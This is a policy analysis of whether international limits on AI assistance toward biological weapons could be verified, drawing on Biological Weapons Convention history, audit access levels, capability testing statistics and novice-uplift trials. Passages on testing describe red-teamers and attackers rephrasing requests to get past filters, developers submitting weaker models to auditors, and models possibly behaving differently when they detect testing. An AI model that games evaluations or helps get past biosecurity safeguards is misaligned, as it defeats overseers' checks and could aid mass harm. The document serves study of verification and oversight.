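# Whether compliance with international red lines on AI and biology could be verified

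## What would a red line on AI and biology forbid, and what would verifying it involve?

An AI-bio red line is an agreed limit on the help AI may give towards biological weapons, which no AI developer or state may cross. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, already bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons themselves, though no international body checks whether its members comply. As of early December 2026, there is no binding international limit on AI's help towards such weapons, only proposals and some first diplomatic steps.

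The most specific wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, where participants proposed five red lines in March 2024. The weapons clause of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forbids any AI system to "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons capable of mass killing, and rules out breaches of the two treaties that ban biological and chemical arms. The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds, and wanted access to world markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

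A broader campaign followed in September 2025, when more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away. The call lists engineered pandemics first among the dangers, but leaves governments to decide what the red lines should be.

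After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents (*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026), and the Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). The dialogue may yet matter for verification because its agenda includes sharing testing methods (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026), and two governments that test models differently will struggle to judge each other's results. The incident channel is for reporting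 problems that have already occurred, and it does not require either side to show the other a model. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described no limit concerning biology (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

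Britain's proposal comes closest to providing for verification. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. One of the compact's four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks of their models, and another is that AI stays out of the hands of "bad actors". The announcement does not mention biological weapons, and confirming that a company manages its risks would not show that its model stays below any particular red line.

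### Dual use and the two kinds of model

A red line on AI and biology is hard to draw because much of biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge, equipment or software serves both peaceful and hostile purposes. A vaccine researcher has to understand how a virus enters cells and escapes antibodies, and so would somebody who wanted to make the virus more dangerous.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a closed session in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines. One draft line that won support there would stop AI systems from generating protein sequences or molecular structures that "could be used to manufacture" known or new agents. Read literally, that covers a good deal of ordinary medical research, since vaccine designers work on the proteins of dangerous viruses. A drafter can narrow the rule by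 requiring harmful intent, but then a verifier has to find out what the user meant to do.

The type of model also matters. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, learns many tasks, including some in biology. The main worry is that it could coach people who lack training by explaining, planning and troubleshooting. A biological AI model learns from biological data and predicts or designs things like proteins or genomes. Its user typically needs more expertise, both to know what to ask for and to make the result in a laboratory, but it might give an expert something no textbook contains.

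A chatbot can refuse a request, but a protein-design model takes in data and returns data, often with no sign of what the user wants the output for. Its safeguards therefore tend to be the choice of training data or control over who gets access. A general-purpose model can also operate a biological one on a user's behalf, so a rule that covered only one type of model would leave an obvious loophole.

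### Four kinds of rule

People who call for a red line on AI and biology may have different rules in mind. A ceiling on capability forbids building or releasing a model that can do certain things. A duty to maintain safeguards allows the capable model but requires its developer to prevent users from getting dangerous help from it. A limit on inputs restricts the training data or the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A ban on use allows the model but forbids people to use it for weapons work.

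| Rule | What a verifier would have to see | Who holds the evidence | What a violation would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | Tests of the model with its safeguards off, and proof that the tested model is the real one | The developer | A model that scores above the threshold, even if nobody has misused it |
| Duty to maintain safeguards | Filters, refusals, user checks and security, and attempts to defeat them | The developer and any company that hosts the model | A release whose protections are missing or easy to bypass |
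| Limit on training data or compute | Dataset records, chip inventories, logs of training runs | The developer, data-centre operators, chip suppliers | Training on excluded data, or an unregistered run above the FLOP limit |
| Ban on use for weapons work | What users asked for and why, and what they did in the laboratory | The users, the model's host, sometimes a state's own military | A weapons team that uses any model, even a weak one |

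The same situation can break one rule and comply with another. A very capable model with excellent safeguards would breach a limit on capability but meet a requirement for safeguards. A mediocre model used in a weapons laboratory would breach only a ban on using AI for biological weapons work, and the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from doing that work.

Limits on compute look the easiest to check, because chips and electricity are physical and an inspector can count them. But compute is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Participants in The Future Society's session warned, when discussing loss of control over AI, that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. The problem is worse in biology, where specialised models have generally needed far less compute than the largest general-purpose ones. A compute limit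 designed for chatbots could miss them.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, separates unacceptable uses by people from unacceptable behaviours of systems. Its example of a behavioural line is that a system must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, however the user phrases them. The explanation that follows is narrower and rules out detailed help to an "unauthorised user". This may mean that some users, such as defensive researchers, are authorised. If so, the model would still be able to give such help, and the verifier would have to examine the developer's list of approved users as well as the model's refusals.

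### A worked example: "substantially increase the ability"

The IDAIS clause could be read as a limit on a model's capabilities or, equally, as a requirement for safeguards. A model that could help but reliably refuses does not increase anyone's ability, at least until someone steals it or gets past the refusals. Drafters would have to choose between the two readings, because the same model will produce different test results with its safeguards on and off. They would then have to settle four more things before anyone could run a test.

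The clause refers to the ability of "actors", which includes a lone novice, a biology graduate, a terrorist group with money and a state programme with experienced staff. Patient explanation might help the novice a great deal and the state programme hardly at all, while a new design tool might do the reverse. A test on one group is therefore weak evidence about the others.

Whether a model's help counts as "substantial" depends on the baseline, which could be a person with textbooks and a search engine or a person with last year's AI models. If each new model is compared only with the models already in circulation, every release can add a modest amount that isn't "substantial" while the total increase becomes large. A fixed baseline, such as a person without any AI, avoids this problem. But the red line would then eventually forbid a new model for giving help that everybody can already get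 from an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to copy).

**On which tasks.** The first half of the clause mentions only design. A working weapon also requires acquisition, production and delivery, and help with those steps would arguably fall outside that wording. The reference to the BWC may close the gap, since the treaty covers development and production, but it is unclear whether the AI system or the "actors" must not violate the convention. Testers also cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they need harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and the parties would have to agree that the resemblance is close enough.

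How much a model helps can be hard to judge from a trial. In an invented example, 100 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with internet access alone, and 10 succeed. Another 100 attempt it with the model as well, and 15 succeed. That is a rise of five percentage points, which sounds small, or a 50% increase in successes, which sounds large. Chance also makes the estimate imprecise. The usual 95% interval for the difference runs from about minus 4 points to plus 14, so the result is consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that more than doubles the success rate.

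With evidence like that, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. IDAIS put it on developers, who would have to use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to demonstrate "convincingly" that their systems will not cross the line. The developer in the invented trial fails under that rule, but would not be found in breach if an accuser had to prove one.

The OECD post also places the burden of proving compliance on developers, once policymakers and experts have made the line precise. It suggests marking one boundary where behaviour is plainly acceptable and another where it is plainly not, then shrinking the grey area between them case by case. On whether developers of current language models could prove compliance, the post says "probably they cannot", and it would have them start again. This position is coherent, but it could stop a large part of the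 industry, and governments in a race with one another have reason to resist it. It also requires an authority with power over the developer, which a national regulator has but a foreign government does not.

### Judging compliance

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. Inspectors, satellites and test results provide facts, but someone must decide whether an odd fact is a mistake, a technical lapse or cheating, and whether it is serious enough to act on. In agreements between states, governments decide this by weighing the evidence alongside everything else they believe about the other side.

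Nobody should expect perfect detection, and arms control has rarely demanded it. The usual standard is "effective" verification, which Paul Nitze, an American arms-control adviser, explained to the US Senate in 1988 during hearings on the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He said it meant that if the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would find out in time to respond and deny it the benefit. Verification can meet this standard even if it misses small or harmless breaches.

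The standard rests partly on deterrence. Suppose a yearly inspection has only a 30% chance of catching a particular violation. Over five years, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, which might deter a government that fears exposure. But this figure is correct only if the inspections are independent, and a government that has fooled inspectors once has probably learned how to do it again. Detection within five years may also be too late.

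AI fits the standard badly on timing. A country that hid a few missiles gained little until it had hidden many, which took years. An AI model can be used from the day its training ends and copied in hours. If a company hosts the model on its own servers, a regulator who finds a problem can have the company repair the filters or withdraw the model. Once the company has published the weights, they cannot be recalled, so "in time" has to mean before publication. Limits on compute have an advantage here because a large training run takes weeks or months to produce a finished model.

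Supporters of verification can point out that turning a model's advice into a weapon still requires obtaining materials and doing laboratory work, and that each step gives investigators another chance to detect the effort. This argument is fair for a novice but weaker for a state, which may already have the laboratories and staff and can describe both as defensive.

State violations therefore need separate treatment from those of companies and individuals. When a company releases a model above the limit, or a person misuses one, that country's government normally sides with the investigators and can demand records, interview staff and prosecute. Other states then mainly need to know whether that government has adequate rules and enforces them, which is roughly what the international audit in the IDAIS proposal would examine. When the state itself is the violator, the government under suspicion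 also controls access to the evidence. Even thorough company audits would show little about a model that a military laboratory trained for itself.

The experts in London thought that rivalry between the United States and China, together with the strategic value of offensive weapons, made a new binding treaty unlikely. Several of them preferred to extend the Biological Weapons Convention to AI through court rulings and legal interpretation. Governments would then not have to negotiate a new ban, but the AI rule would be part of a treaty that has never had inspectors.

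## What does the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification show?

The BWC has no inspectors because the governments that negotiated it decided they could manage without them. Diplomats had spent years trying to ban chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, since armies relied on them far less. President Nixon gave up the American offensive programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers considered germ weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, and Western governments doubted that inspectors could pick out a weapons programme among ordinary laboratories.

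The 1972 convention therefore banned biological weapons completely but included few means of checking or enforcing compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. An early British draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators dropped that provision.

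The Soviet government signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons work. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that operated under the cover of a civilian drug and vaccine organisation and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for over a decade about whether to believe them. Foreign governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

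This history shows only that a government broke a ban that nobody was checking, although it is often cited as proof that a ban on biological weapons cannot be verified. Iraq offers better evidence about inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told UN inspectors that it had made no biological weapons and that its plant at Al Hakam produced animal feed. The inspectors added up the bacterial growth medium that Iraq had imported and found many tonnes more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, and the next month, after a senior official defected, it admitted putting them into weapons. Inspectors can therefore uncover a hidden programme, but in Iraq this took four years, even with sweeping powers over a defeated country under sanctions.

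### From VEREX to the collapse of 2001

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The group reported in 1993 on 21 measures. Some, such as studying satellite images and scientific publications, could be done from a distance, while others required people on site to interview staff, take samples or audit records. The experts concluded that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying, but combinations could raise confidence.

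Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required each country to declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories and some of its vaccine plants. An international staff would have made short visits to randomly selected declared sites, and any member could have requested an investigation of a site it suspected.

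The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and said that further redrafting would not fix it. He argued that it would not catch cheats, who would do their weapons work at undeclared sites or remove evidence before a visit. He also thought the visits would put biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk, a major concern for the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. Finally, he objected that the protocol could weaken export controls, because importing countries would use it to challenge refusals to sell them equipment.

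Defenders of the protocol, among them the British specialists Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, thought the rejection was a serious mistake. They argued that the protocol was meant to increase transparency and deter cheats, and that nobody had promised it would always detect cheating. A government with something to hide would have had to keep a false account consistent for years, while other countries compared it with their own intelligence. They also argued that hosts could have protected trade secrets by controlling what visitors saw, and that chemical companies were already living with more intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

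Some of the protocol's defenders also unfairly accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling the protocol both too weak and too intrusive. A visit can miss a weapons programme and still expose a company's process, and the more a host may conceal to protect its secrets, the more easily it can fool visitors. Washington had a weaker case on what to do instead. Without the protocol, there would be no compulsory declarations or visits, and it is hard to see how that made cheating more difficult.

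### A ban that depends on purpose

Compliance is hard to check partly because the treaty defines what it forbids by purpose rather than by a list of germs. Members may not hold any biological agent or toxin "of types and in quantities" that peaceful or protective purposes cannot justify. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports on the treaty's meetings, explains that the main advantage of this "general purpose criterion" is that it also covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. A virus designed with AI next year would fall under the 1972 text without amendment.

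Finding a dangerous bacterium in a freezer does not prove a violation, because a vaccine laboratory may need the same bacterium. Extreme quantities can help identify a violation, as they did in Iraq, but a small stock of a living agent can be grown into a large one. Even equipment that looks like part of a weapon can be ambiguous. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, without any germs in it. Both sides agreed on what the CIA had built, but American officials said they needed to understand the threat, while some treaty experts thought the project came close to breaking the ban or broke it.

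Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, applies the same point to AI. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, he writes that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. His example comes from a threat report that Anthropic had released that month. A user asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help with research that had both peaceful and hostile applications. The stated aim was to weaken a pathogen (attenuation), which is a standard way to make vaccines. Claude supplied information, and Anthropic's automated filters did not block it.

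Anthropic tried to judge intent from a combination of signals: whether the work involved pathogens with pandemic potential, the user's country, the credibility of their institution, the maturity of the research, and whether they were hiding their identity or location. This is a sensible way to identify a suspicious individual, but it would probably work much less well against a government, whose weapons scientists can work at a respected institute, under their own names, on research that looks mature.

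A state's intent can also change while its laboratories stay the same. Paxton argues that intent depends on larger goals, such as security or prestige, which shift. He warns that rivals tend to assume the worst of each other and that suspicion in one field spreads to others. If China came to believe that the United States wanted to dominate it through AI, it might see American biodefence work as more threatening.

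### What the treaty has instead

Members are asked to submit yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and laws, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs). These reports are the main source of information, but nobody checks them on the members' behalf, and many members do not send one. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives figures from the treaty's small support unit. Of the 189 states that belonged to the treaty in mid-2025, 136 had reported at least once since 2020, but only 60 had done so every year. Another 18 had reported only before 2020, and 35 had never reported since the system began in 1987.

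Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps in reporting by the 35 states mainly to staff shortages and the work of collecting information from several ministries. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of a weapons program, and a complete one may not be much better evidence that a state has none, since the Soviet Union submitted CBMs while it ran Biopreparat.

In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a policy brief for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) propose grading members to distinguish those that can't comply from those that choose not to. The grades run from "in compliance", through "in process of building compliance", to "purposeful non-compliance". A designated body would compare the CBMs with reports that countries already make to the World Health Organization and the UN Security Council. It would also watch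 for signs such as unusual outbreaks or purchases, and countries could appeal against their grades. Zakaria and Naik no longer trust lists of dangerous pathogens, because scientists can now alter a seemingly harmless organism to make it dangerous. They also think that watching only the highest-security laboratories is not enough, since a threat could come from a network of small ones with AI design tools and benchtop DNA synthesisers.

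The scale would be useful for lower-stakes cases, such as a country that has no biosafety law and needs legal help and funding more than an accusation. It would help less with the hard cases, because the body would have to prove intent before it could grade a country as purposefully non-compliant, and proving intent was the problem to begin with.

Governments have been discussing reforms since 2022 in a Working Group that must report to the treaty's review conference in 2027. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, calls for a verification regime as one of three pillars of the reformed treaty. On verification, the Working Group's draft would only set up another working group to continue the discussion. In February 2026 the United States wanted to confine that discussion to the ban itself and the duty to destroy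 stocks, while many other countries wanted it to cover more of the treaty.

By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and members can withdraw their agreement to any part if the whole fails. Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction of the talks in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Export controls, one of the American concerns in 2001, were still among the most contested subjects, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also found. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that the whole process risked "imploding" without agreement.

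The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that, as the session began, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week. Agreement would send the recommendations to the 2027 conference but would not create any inspectors.

### The offer of an AI verification system

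In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had avoided binding verification for decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, found no further American action by early December. Guthrie's daily reports on the August 2026 session describe American positions on donors, biosecurity guidelines and legal wording, but no American plan for an AI system.

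Software could help with some of the work. Smith and colleagues suggest using language models to turn CBMs, many of which arrive as scanned documents, into data that can be compared from year to year. Software could also search publications and satellite images for anomalies worth investigating. But Smith and colleagues describe the evidence as incomplete and easy to misread, and note that the treaty has no body that could assess an AI system's findings or hear a challenge to them. In their judgement, the idea was still at the stage of exploratory discussion in March 2026. Fluegel agrees that AI will not solve verification, and would rather treat the speech as a political opening, for example by offering poorer members American AI tools for research and reporting. Those tools might well improve the reporting, but they would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. Without that right,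 an AI system would mostly analyse what governments chose to disclose.

There is also a statistical problem. Imagine a world with 10,000 relevant laboratories, five of which are secretly working on weapons. (These numbers are invented.) An AI detector has 99% sensitivity, so it flags 99% of the violators, and 99% specificity, so it correctly clears 99% of the innocent laboratories. It would be expected to produce:

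- 5 × 0.99, or about 5 true alarms
- 9,995 × 0.01, or about 100 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 21 is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, specificity would have to rise to about 99.95%.

An alarm can lead to a visit instead of an accusation, so the 100 false alarms need not each cause a diplomatic quarrel. The detector has cut 10,000 sites to about 105, which is a manageable number to visit. Before the pandemic, Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year. If a visit were an independent test of the same accuracy, it would clear all but about one of the innocent laboratories and still catch nearly all the violators.

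In practice the second test would not be independent of the first. A vaccine laboratory whose purchasing records look suspicious because it works with a dangerous pathogen will also look suspicious to a visitor. The 99% figures are optimistic too. Developers would have very few confirmed weapons programmes to test the detector on, and a government that knew which signs triggered an alarm would change its behaviour. If sensitivity against such a government fell to 40%, the detector would find two of the five violators and still raise 100 false alarms.

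### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI agreement would start with some of the same difficulties, including dual use and commercial secrecy. Secrecy may be a worse problem for AI. A visitor to a drug factory might learn part of a valuable process, but someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has taken the whole product. Verifiers may be able to test a model without holding its weights, but any government that remembers the failure of the convention's draft verification protocol in 2001 will want to settle what access they get before it signs.

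How far the problem of intent carries over to AI depends on the rule. A ban on using AI for weapons work would face it in full, but a ceiling on capability would avoid most of it, because a developer's motives don't affect a model's test score. The BWC's drafters could hardly have set such a ceiling, because banning the ability to make biological weapons would have outlawed much of microbiology. AI negotiators could set one, but it would prohibit some models built for good reasons and would need regular revision, whereas the BWC's test of purpose has lasted half a century without any.

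A model is also easier to examine than a laboratory in one respect, because a tester can ask it the same questions many times. If the rule concerns what the model can do, the answers bear directly on compliance. This works only if the tester has been given the model.

The number of parties under inspection also matters. Only a few companies build the most capable general-purpose models, and they train them in very large data centres. If 20 developers were subject to a rule and one was breaking it, a test with the same 99% accuracy would usually catch the violator, and would raise a false alarm in only about one round of testing out of five. The base-rate problem almost disappears with so few developers, but it becomes much larger if the verifier has to monitor users instead. With 100 million users, of whom 100 are malicious, the same accuracy would produce about a million false alarms. The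 small number of companies also doesn't make biological AI models easier to verify, because university groups can build those too.

An AI agreement may be politically easier in one way, because it could begin with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, rather than with 189 governments deciding by consensus. But the 2001 protocol failed because the United States, which had the most valuable secrets, decided that the harm from visits to its own sites would outweigh what visits revealed. Both governments would have reason to decide the same about AI. They might decide differently because each would get to inspect its main competitor, which the protocol's random visits to vaccine plants never offered the United States.

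## Could audits and shared testing show that a declared model stays within the limit?

A declared model is one that a developer or government has disclosed to the verifier. The verifier doesn't have to look for it, but still has to find out what it can do. The usual proposal is a third-party audit, in which a body independent of the developer examines the model, its safeguards or the developer's records. Much of this work consists of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do or help a person do.

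### Access and question sets

An audit begins with an agreement on what the auditor may see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities of the possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model and train it further, which can reveal abilities that ordinary requests miss.

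Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads auditors to overlook dangerous abilities. Too little time has the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. An international agreement would have to. To check that a model stays within a capability limit, the auditor would also need a version with its safeguards off.

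The cheapest tests are automatically graded question sets, which testers can repeat on every new version. They can measure what a model knows and whether it can solve short problems, such as working out why a virology experiment failed. But leading models already outperform human experts on several of these sets. A red line drawn at expert-level scores would therefore forbid models in wide use, and a test can no longer distinguish between models once they all score near the top.

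Scores are also less exact than they look. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the agreed limit were 85%, an auditor could not tell from this score whether the model exceeded it.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

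A high score is usually good evidence of ability, because a model is unlikely to give hundreds of correct answers by luck. It can mislead if the questions were in the training data or the model found the answers online, but an auditor can guard against both by writing new questions and reading the transcripts. A low score gives only a lower bound on ability, because somebody with better instructions, more attempts or more useful software might get a higher score from the same model.

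The result therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability before they score it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, recommends using 70–80% of the questions to improve the instructions and settings and holding back the rest for the final score. Without this separation, testers can fit their instructions to particular questions and overstate what the model can do.

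Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In hacking tests, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 tasks. On 45 of the tasks, one of the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt would often have given the wrong impression.

Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3% per attempt. At a true rate of 3%, a user who made another 100 attempts would have a roughly 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. That would help an attacker only if they could recognise the right answer, which a novice in biology often can't. The bound applies only to the instructions and tools that the auditor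 used, and a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested.

Tests can therefore show only that a capable team tried for a stated time, with stated tools, and failed to get dangerous help from the model. By itself, that isn't the convincing demonstration the IDAIS scientists wanted from developers. The parties to an agreement would have to decide how much testing effort is enough.

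### Experts and novices

In expert red-teaming, biologists and security specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, changing their approach as they go. One successful conversation can establish a breach, but a failed attempt mostly reflects the testers' skill and persistence.

Biological AI models are harder to test this way because testers may have to make a designed protein or genome to learn whether it works. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which organisations in China, the United States and Russia endorsed, warns against laboratory work that could create something dangerous and suggests safe substitute experiments.

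The most direct way to learn whether a chatbot helps novices is to compare the results of novices who have it with those of novices who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without their safety filters. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

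Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI making novices much less successful or more than twice as successful. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

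Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 69% of its members succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

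Participants' transcripts analysed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggest that the need for hands-on skill does not protect us from novices with chatbots. The task required people to choose DNA fragments and a method of joining them before doing any laboratory work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded at the manual part, although people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

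The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The trial also took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, which is far too slow for a check before release. Computer-based tests are faster but can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%.

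Developers under time pressure may settle for a much smaller test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used the company's new model, Beam, to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial included no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant. The baseline was also another current model, which would let small increases add up over several releases.

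### Safeguards and the deployed model

If the rule is a duty to maintain safeguards, the auditor tests the version of the model that the public will use. Question sets such as *BioTIER* (2026) measure how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests in biology. A high refusal rate shows that obvious requests fail, but attackers will rephrase their requests, so specialists also need to try to bypass the filters. An auditor can more confidently establish facts such as whether a filter is running, whether the company checks the identity of users with special access, and what staff did after the last alarm.

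The auditor also has to confirm that the public is using the model that passed the tests. A developer could submit a weaker version for testing or change the model afterward. The auditor can record a hash of the weights, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, but this doesn't prove that the company's servers are running that file. Special hardware can provide evidence of what a server has loaded. A cheaper check is to put the same questions to the public model at unannounced times. A model's output varies even at its most predictable settings, so the auditor has to compare patterns over many questions instead of looking for exact matches. NAAIMES also warns that different hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities. An honest developer could therefore fail this check, and the parties would need a way to resolve discrepancies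 before anyone alleged cheating.

### Keeping the tests and the weights secret

The last step is a report, and the auditor can't publish all of it. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain correct answers about how to make them. Even harmless questions lose their value once they are public, because later models may be trained on them.

ISED suggests withholding hazardous questions while explaining how the testers wrote and checked them. The public would get a general account, trusted governments would see more, and the developer would receive the details it needs to fix the model. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, proposes similar tiers for biology. This is a sensible way to publish results, but other governments would have to trust a test they have not seen.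 If a tester reported that a Chinese model had crossed the line and refused to show the questions, the Chinese government could reasonably reject the finding.

Even allied governments may withhold information from each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should keep some categories of information from their partners in other countries.

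Audits could also expose the developer's secrets. Even grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design, and someone with deeper access might steal the weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with precautions that are routine in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, escorts, vetted staff and logs of everything an auditor opens. They also discuss secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip that can run a test without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the tester. Enclaves are not yet efficient enough for routine use on very large models. Both sides would also have to trust the chip, and China might not trust an American one.

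On-site testing looks more practical for now. Each government could bring its own test questions to a sealed computer at the developer's site, run them, and leave with only the scores and an agreed sample of the answers. The questions would have to stay hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass.

### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which wrote the guidance on automated tests, is the closest thing to an international testing body. It dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement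 and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as name. The United Kingdom is its coordinator for 2026.

Members have run three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tested a Meta model on general knowledge, invented facts and several languages. The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, which Seah and colleagues report in full, tested AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. None tested whether models help with biological weapons.

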